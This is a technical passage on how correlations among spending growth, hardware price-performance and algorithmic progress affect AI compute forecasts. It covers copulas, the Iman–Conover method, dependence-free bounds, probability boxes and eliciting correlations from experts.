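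Two optional settings reduce investment. One makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research, as a company might if its rivals could copy the results. The other leaves the planner unsure whether AI will ever be able to do every task. Even with this uncertainty, Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes more than a fifth of yearly output being reinvested in automation.

GATE can't show how closely hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and spending are linked in practice. Its planner tends to increase spending on chips, hardware research and software research together because all three serve the same goal. In real markets, different firms make these decisions with different information and budgets.

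### Why the parameters can still be correlated

Once causal links are added, the model calculates whether spending growth and algorithmic growth are correlated, so the forecaster no longer has to make an assumption about it. The independence assumption now applies to the model's own uncertain inputs, which can also be correlated.

The clearest example is λ, the response to research spending. *GATE* uses the same default for hardware and software, based on one estimate for Stockfish, a chess program. Epoch AI chose Stockfish because it had by far the best data, then multiplied the estimate by 0.35 because research labour grows by a smaller percentage than the research budget. If the estimate or the multiplier is wrong, hardware and software progress in the model will both respond too strongly or too weakly to spending. Drawing the two values of λ independently would understate the uncertainty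 in their combined effect.

Other parameters need correlations because together they have to reproduce the same past. According to *GATE*, the most reliable evidence is about the ratio λ/φ, so a higher λ should usually come with a higher φ. For software, the allowed ranges are 0.0625 to 1 for λ and 0.1 to 1 for φ, so combining the extremes gives ratios from 0.0625 to 10. (The table of defaults appears to swap the lowest value of λ with its default.) Before any limit is applied, a tenfold increase in research spending would eventually improve algorithms by 15 percent at the lowest ratio, by a factor of 2.7 at the default ratio, and by a factor of ten billion at the highest.

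The overall speed θ has to change as well. Epoch AI calculated the default θ from the other parameters and the current rate of progress. If a user raises λ for software from 0.14 to 1 and leaves θ unchanged, algorithms start out improving hundreds of millions of times too fast.

Shared causes outside the model are another source of correlation. Investor confidence, for example, affects every kind of AI spending. Davidson enters the growth of each kind as a separate input, so he correlated them. GATE's planner chooses all kinds of spending together, so the model already includes this correlation.

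*GATE* also offers preset scenarios that set its parameters to their 5th or 95th percentiles. A user who treats the results as a 90 percent interval assumes that the inputs are perfectly correlated, which is also the assumption behind Hadshar's "most aggressive" and "most conservative" cases.

### Which kind of model gives the wider range?

When Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, it suggested that extrapolation can overstate the chance of especially long timelines. The argument is that slow progress stays slow for decades when extrapolated, whereas in an endogenous model even slow progress eventually produces AI that speeds up research. Davidson similarly argues that even if full automation takes an enormous amount of compute, AI that adds trillions of dollars to the economy might take much less, and could help achieve full automation.

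His results fit this argument, since they differ from Cotra's mainly at the late end:

| | Cotra | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Early end | 8% by 2030 | 10% by late 2029 |
| Median | 2052 | 2043 |
| Late end | 78% by 2100 | 80% by 2070 |

Davidson reaches about the same probability thirty years earlier, even though he includes uncertainty about growth and Cotra does not. Part of the difference has causes other than feedback. He cut the probability that the requirement exceeds every anchor from 10 to 4 percent, which on its own would raise Cotra's figure for 2100 to about 83 percent. He also assumed that spending would grow faster and that developers could make up for smaller training runs by running models for longer. Even with feedback, his forecast has a long tail, with a 90th percentile of 2100 or later.

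The objection to endogenous models is that they replace a measured trend with several quantities that are much harder to measure. If research inputs grow 25 percent a year for a long time, algorithmic efficiency ends up doubling every 2.2 years under Davidson's estimate, every 2.9 years under Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, and every 6.3 years under *GATE*'s default. The inputs are not quite the same, since *GATE* counts dollars and allows for their falling value, but a forecaster who knows only a research budget would have to choose among these numbers.

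Extrapolation avoids this choice as long as the conditions behind the trend continue. It is probably the better guide for the next few years if investment keeps growing at its recent rate, as Davidson's table suggests. If investment is about to slow, or AI is about to do most of the research, the past trend is a poor guide and even a rough equation is more useful. A model with the right structure can still forecast badly if its inputs are wrong, and several of Davidson's inputs proved much too low.

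An endogenous model's narrower range is therefore only as reliable as the feedback that produces it. *GATE* describes the evidence for many of its key parameters as very limited, and Davidson lists the returns to software research among the inputs that most affect his results. A forecaster who draws these parameters from ranges wide enough to reflect that uncertainty, and correlates them appropriately, could easily get a forecast range as wide as an extrapolation's.

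## How can a forecaster bound the result when the correlation is unknown?

A forecaster can recalculate the date under every plausible correlation, or work out the most extreme dates that any relationship among the three growth rates allows. In the earlier example, which closes a gap of 6 OOM in a median of 6 years, the standard deviation of total growth must lie between 0.06 and 0.34 OOM a year. If total growth is also normally distributed, the 10–90% range for the date is 5.6–6.5 years at its narrowest and 4.2–10.6 years at its widest. Without that assumption, the upper end of the range could be nearly 15 years.

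### Sweeping the correlations

The simplest method is to choose a plausible range for each pair's correlation, run the forecast for many combinations and note the earliest and latest results. Suppose a forecaster considers −0.2 to 0.6 plausible for spending and algorithms, 0 to 0.5 for spending and price-performance, and −0.2 to 0.3 for price-performance and algorithms. With the example's inputs, the 10–90% range is 4.8 to 8.1 years when all three correlations are at their lowest values and 4.4 to 9.6 years when all are at their highest. Two runs are enough here because raising any of the correlations widens the range. If the model has upper limits on spending or algorithms, the forecaster needs to run a grid of values, since correlation can also move the median.

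Some combinations are impossible. If spending growth is strongly correlated with both of the other rates, those two cannot have a strong negative correlation with each other. Call the three correlations a, b and c. They are possible only if each lies between −1 and 1 and

1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c² ≥ 0

A correlation matrix that passes this kind of test is positive semi-definite, which means that no weighted sum of the three rates has a negative variance. If all three correlations equal ρ and each rate is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the variance of the sum of the rates is 3 + 6ρ. Variance cannot be negative, so ρ cannot be below −0.5.

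The variance formula can give a plausible result even when the correlations are impossible. If every pair has a correlation of −0.6, the example's standard deviations give total growth a standard deviation of 0.11, which looks reasonable, but no three quantities can all be correlated that way. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) found in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* that many simulation programs do not check for impossible correlation matrices. The risk is greatest when a forecaster takes each correlation from a different study or from judgement.

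The upper limit of 0.34 is the earlier result for perfect correlation. The lower limit of 0.06 occurs when spending and price-performance are perfectly correlated with each other and both have a correlation of −1 with algorithms, so that their combined 0.14 offsets part of the 0.20 for algorithms. These limits hold for distributions of any shape, but converting them into dates requires knowing the shape of the distribution of total growth. That distribution may not be normal even if all three rates are normally distributed, because the rates may depend on each other in ways that a correlation does not capture.

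### One shared cause

A forecaster who finds it hard to judge three correlations can instead judge how strongly each growth rate depends on a shared cause, such as the general enthusiasm for AI. A common-factor model writes each rate as

g_i = μ_i + σ_i × (λ_i × F + √(1 − λ_i²) × e_i)

F is the shared cause and e_i is everything that affects only rate i. F and the e_i are all independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loading λ_i is the correlation between rate i and F, and the correlation between two rates is the product of their loadings. The resulting correlation matrix is always valid.

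Loadings of 0.7 for spending, 0.3 for price-performance and 0.6 for algorithms, again illustrative, imply correlations of 0.42 between spending and algorithms, 0.21 between spending and price-performance, and 0.18 between price-performance and algorithms. The 10–90% range for closing the gap is 4.5 to 9.2 years, and the shared cause accounts for 56 percent of the variance in total growth. The model also produces scenarios that are easy to explain. If the shared cause is one standard deviation worse than expected, average growth falls to 0.80 OOM a year and the gap closes in 7.5 years, compared with 5 years if it is one standard deviation better.

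A single shared cause cannot make all three correlations negative, or exactly one of them negative. It therefore cannot represent a chip shortage that slows hardware progress and speeds up algorithmic progress while both still rise with spending. It also cannot produce some sets of positive correlations. For example, correlations of 0.5 between spending and algorithms, 0.3 between spending and price-performance, and 0.1 between algorithms and price-performance can occur together, but a single shared cause would produce them only if spending had a loading above 1, which is impossible. A forecaster can fix this by adding another shared cause that affects only two of the rates.

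The model assumes that the leftover parts e_i are independent. Ferson and colleagues discuss a more ambitious version of this approach, which replaces a dependent input with an equation for how the dependence arises plus a random error. They point out that the leftover errors must be fully independent, not just uncorrelated. They also warn that the extra modelling can become prohibitive. In their example, an analyst assessing the risk of wildfires started by rocket explosions would have to model how the rocket breaks into fragments and how Florida's wind and humidity vary together.

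A forecaster can also count the same link twice. If the model already has an equation in which spending speeds up algorithmic progress, the loadings should cover only the dependence that this equation leaves out.

### Drawing correlated inputs

Most simulations need individual draws of the growth rates, and the rates may not be normal. A copula is a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution. It lets a forecaster choose the dependence without changing any of the distributions. The Gaussian copula, also called the normal copula, borrows its pattern of dependence from correlated normal variables:

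1. Choose the three correlations and check that they are possible.
2. Draw three independent numbers W₁, W₂ and W₃ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Combine them into correlated numbers, with Z_S = W₁, Z_A = ρ_SA × W₁ + √(1 − ρ_SA²) × W₂, and Z_H = ρ_SH × W₁ + c × W₂ + √(1 − ρ_SH² − c²) × W₃. Here c = (ρ_HA − ρ_SA × ρ_SH)/√(1 − ρ_SA²).
4. Convert each Z into a percentile of the normal distribution.
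5. Take the growth rate at that percentile of its own distribution.
6. Calculate the date, then repeat from step 2.

If ρ_SA is 0.5 and a run draws W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 0, then Z_S is 1 and Z_A is 0.5, which are the 84th and 69th percentiles. In the example, that run has spending growing by 0.50 OOM a year and algorithmic efficiency by 0.58.

If the forecaster has rank correlations r, step 1 requires converting them with ρ = 2 sin(πr/6). The difference is small. For example, a rank correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.52.

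The Iman–Conover method is more convenient for someone who already has a set of independent draws, for example from a model like the Direct Approach. It keeps every drawn value and changes only which values appear together. aggregate's *The Iman-Conover Method*, part of the documentation for a statistical software package, gives the procedure in detail. In outline:

1. Put the n draws of each growth rate in a separate column.
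2. Make a reference table of the same size. Fill each column with n values spaced evenly by percentile across a normal distribution, and shuffle each column separately.
3. Transform the reference table to remove any correlation that the shuffling produced by chance and to add the desired correlations.
4. Reorder each column of growth rates to match the ranks in the reference table. If the largest reference value for spending is in row 7, the largest draw of spending growth goes in row 7 too.
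5. Calculate a date from each row.

Iman and Conover (1980), in *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, tested an early version of the method that used whole-number ranks in the reference table. In 100 trials with a target rank correlation of 0.75, the correlation averaged 0.724 in samples of 15 draws (standard deviation 0.062) and 0.743 in samples of 100 draws (standard deviation 0.009). The method is therefore accurate enough for a forecast with thousands of runs. The documentation for *cornode*, an R function that applies the method, still advises users to check the correlations they get.

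Using only part of a reordered sample can cause problems because some programs leave one column sorted from lowest to highest. The first thousand rows might then contain only runs with slow spending growth.

### Why the copula matters as well as the correlation

A correlation coefficient does not determine how often two growth rates are extreme together. At the same correlation, a t copula produces joint extremes more often than a Gaussian copula. To use a t copula, a forecaster multiplies all three Z values in a run by the same random number, √(ν/Q), where Q is drawn from a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. The forecaster then converts the results into percentiles of a t distribution instead of a normal one. Large multipliers are more common when ν is lower.

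A large multiplier pushes all three values away from the centre in the same run. If the rates are positively correlated, they will usually all be unusually high or all unusually low. With a correlation of 0.5 and ν = 4, two rates both fall below their 1st percentiles in about 2.9 runs per 1,000, compared with 1.3 under the Gaussian copula. Even at zero correlation, an extreme value for one rate makes an extreme value for another more likely, in either direction.

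The t copula gives joint booms and joint slumps the same probability. A forecaster may believe that a funding collapse might hit all three factors together, but not expect an equally strong shared boom. The Clayton copula, which makes only joint low values more common, would represent that belief better. The Gumbel copula does the same for high values.

The choice of copula mostly affects the tails, where forecasters have almost no data. A forecaster can run a Gaussian and a t copula with the same correlations and report both results if they give noticeably different probabilities of a very early or very late date.

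### Bounds without a dependence assumption

A forecaster can also drop every assumption about dependence and keep only the three separate distributions. The starting point is a pair of limits on how often two events can happen together. Suppose that spending growth and algorithmic growth each have a 10 percent chance of a slump. Under independence, both slump with a probability of 1 percent. Whatever the dependence, the probability cannot be lower than zero or higher than 10 percent. More generally, if the events have probabilities u and v, the probability of both lies between

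max(u + v − 1, 0) and min(u, v)

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov asked what limits follow for the sum of two variables, and G. D. Makarov published the answer in 1981.

Take two standard normal variables, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each has a 5 percent chance of exceeding 1.645. Their sum can exceed 3.29 only if at least one of them exceeds 1.645, and the probability of that is at most 5 + 5 = 10 percent. The 90th percentile of the sum therefore cannot be higher than 3.29. Schneider (2011), in *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum*, gives the general formula. For any z above zero, the probability that the sum is at most z is no lower than

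2Φ(z/2) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Setting this to 0.9 gives 3.29 again.

Under perfect correlation, the 90th percentile of the sum is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. Perfect correlation gives the largest variance but not the highest 90th percentile. It pairs the highest values of the two variables, which makes a few sums very large but leaves those near the 90th percentile much smaller. A forecaster can get a higher 90th percentile by keeping the perfect pairing for the lowest 90 percent of values and reversing it within the top 10 percent. The highest value of one variable then goes with the lowest value in the other's top 10 percent. Every sum in that group is at least 3.29, although the correlation falls slightly, to about 0.97.

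A sweep that stops at perfect correlation would not cover this case. Ferson and colleagues criticise analysts who treat the result under perfect correlation as an upper bound on risk, although they think that result is often cautious enough in practice.

The same argument works for three growth rates. The forecaster divides the 10 percent among them to get the tightest limit. In the example, the best division gives algorithmic growth a 6.4 percent chance of falling below 0.175 OOM a year, spending growth a 2.7 percent chance of falling below 0.207, and price-performance growth a 0.9 percent chance of falling below 0.026. Total growth can be below the sum of these levels, 0.408, only if at least one rate is below its own level. The probability of that is at most 10 percent, so the 90th percentile of the date is at most 6/0.408, or 14.7 years.

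| Assumption about the three normal growth rates | 10th percentile of the date, years | 90th percentile of the date, years | Chance of a wait over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.6 | 8.5 | 3.9% |
| Perfectly correlated | 4.2 | 10.6 | 12% |
| No assumption about dependence | at least 3.8 | at most 14.7 | at most 29% |

The limits in the last row may be slightly too wide. Makarov's solution is exact for two variables, but *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (2015) explains that it does not carry over directly to three or more. A numerical method called the rearrangement algorithm can find the exact limits, but in this example they cannot be much narrower. If spending and price-performance are perfectly correlated, they act as one variable with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the two-variable solution puts the limit on the 90th percentile at 13.5 years. The true limit is therefore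 between 13.5 and 14.7 years.

These limits apply to one percentile or probability at a time. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) notes that no single joint distribution reaches the bounds at every value. Connecting the latest possible dates for every percentile therefore gives a curve that no actual relationship between the variables could produce, and a mean calculated from that curve would not be valid.

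The worst-case patterns are also contrived. Nobody has a reason to think that spending and algorithmic growth move together except in the top 10 percent, where they move in opposite directions. The bounds are most useful for checking whether dependence matters to a decision. If a government would take the same precautions whether the chance of a wait over ten years was 4 percent or 29 percent, it doesn't need to know the correlations.

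### Partial knowledge helps less than one might expect

Forecasters often know something about the dependence, such as its sign. One strict definition of positive dependence requires two rates to be low together at least as often as they would be if independent, whatever cutoffs define "low". Imposing this condition on the two standard normal variables raises the lowest possible 90th percentile of their sum from −0.25 to 0.96, which rules out unusually narrow forecasts. But it lowers the highest possible 90th percentile only from 3.29 to 3.26.

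Knowing the correlation coefficient can also do little to narrow the bounds. Ferson and colleagues consider two variables that are equally likely to take any whole number from 1 to 25. If the variables are independent, their sum has a 12.5 percent probability of being below 14. If the analyst knows only that their correlation is zero, that probability could be anything from 0 to about 40 percent. In the tails, the bounds are no tighter than if the correlation were unknown. A correlation of 0.5 leaves them almost as wide.

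Forecasters can go seriously wrong if they treat a measured correlation near zero as proof of independence. The risk is smaller when they have reason to expect a simple pattern of dependence. If each growth rate is the sum of many small influences, some of them shared, a joint normal distribution is a sensible approximation, and the correlation then fully describes the dependence.

### When the separate distributions are uncertain too

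A probability box, or p-box, replaces a single distribution with an upper and a lower limit on the probability at every value. For example, a forecaster who thinks algorithmic efficiency improves by an average of between 1.5× and 6× a year, the range of central estimates in earlier sections, can draw one distribution around each extreme. The box contains every distribution between the two curves. The forecaster then combines the slow edges of all the boxes to get the latest dates and the fast edges to get the earliest.

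If the example's other inputs stay the same and the forecaster assumes nothing about dependence, the 10th percentile of the date could be as early as 3.2 years and the 90th later than 50 years. These bounds are too wide to guide most decisions, but they show that much of the uncertainty has nothing to do with correlation. Changing only the average rate of algorithmic progress moves the median from 4.6 to 8.6 years, whereas correlation did not move the median in the original example.

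Ferson and colleagues point out that when a forecaster knows only a range for one of the inputs, and not which values in it are likelier, the limits on the sum are usually the same whether or not the inputs are independent. A forecaster who can't say which rates of algorithmic progress are more plausible therefore gains little from estimating the correlation between algorithmic progress and spending.

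Published estimates may also conflict. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, a 2003 report from Sandia National Laboratories, reviews ways to combine probability boxes from sources that disagree. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) extends Makarov's bounds to cases where the stated distributions may be wrong.

A p-box bounds the possible distributions without showing which of them are likely, so its middle is not a best guess. A forecaster who believes some of the distributions are much more probable than others should express that belief with ordinary probabilities.

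### Asking experts about dependence

Few people can say whether a correlation is 0.3 or 0.5. It is easier to ask how news about one factor would change their forecast of another. An interviewer might proceed as follows:

1. Fix the definitions and the period, for example average growth over the next ten years, since the sign of a link can depend on the period.
2. Ask for a median and a 10–90% range for each growth rate separately.
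3. Ask the expert to imagine learning that spending grew unusually fast, and nothing else. What is the new median for algorithmic growth?
4. Reverse the question, giving news about algorithms and asking about spending.
5. Ask about joint slumps separately.

Under a joint normal distribution, learning that spending growth is one standard deviation above its median should raise the median for algorithmic growth by ρ times the standard deviation of algorithmic growth. In the example, this means learning that spending grew 3.2× a year instead of 2.5×. If an expert then raises the median for algorithms from 3× to 3.6× a year, the rise is 0.08 OOM, and dividing it by the standard deviation of 0.20 gives a correlation of 0.4.

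Asking the question in reverse should give the same correlation. If the expert learns that algorithms improved 4.8× a year, also one standard deviation above the median, their median for spending growth should rise from 2.5× to about 2.75×. If the two answers imply very different correlations, the expert may be thinking only about how one factor causes the other and forgetting that news about the effect is also evidence about the cause.

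Another question avoids standard deviations. If spending growth turns out to be above its median, what is the probability p that algorithmic growth is too? The correlation is then

ρ = sin(π × (p − 0.5))

An answer of 50 percent implies no correlation, 63 percent implies about 0.4, and 67 percent implies 0.5. Most people can't reliably judge a difference of 4 percentage points, so the interviewer should record a range of correlations and test the forecast across that range.

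To assess the risk of joint slumps, the interviewer can ask the expert how likely algorithmic growth is to be in its lowest 10 percent if spending growth is in its own lowest 10 percent. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.4 gives 27 percent. If the expert's answer is much higher, a t or Clayton copula may fit better. After asking about all three pairs, the interviewer should check that the correlations form a valid correlation matrix and go back to the expert if they don't.

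### What a forecast should report

Readers need enough detail to change the dependence and rerun the calculation. A forecast of affordable compute should therefore state:

- the separate distribution for each growth rate, and whether a rate stays fixed throughout a run or changes from year to year;
- the three correlations, the period they apply to, and whether they come from data, a causal model or judgement;
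- the copula or common-factor model, and any links that the model's equations already include;
- the median, the 10–90% range and the probability of any date that matters to a decision, each calculated with independent rates, with the chosen correlations and with perfect correlation;
- the limits on that probability with no assumption about dependence, if someone will rely on it to rule out a very early or very late date.

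A forecaster who publishes a range like Hadshar's, with every input at an extreme, should state that it assumes perfect correlation. If the forecaster also publishes the individual draws, readers can reorder them with the Iman–Conover method to test other correlations without rebuilding the model.
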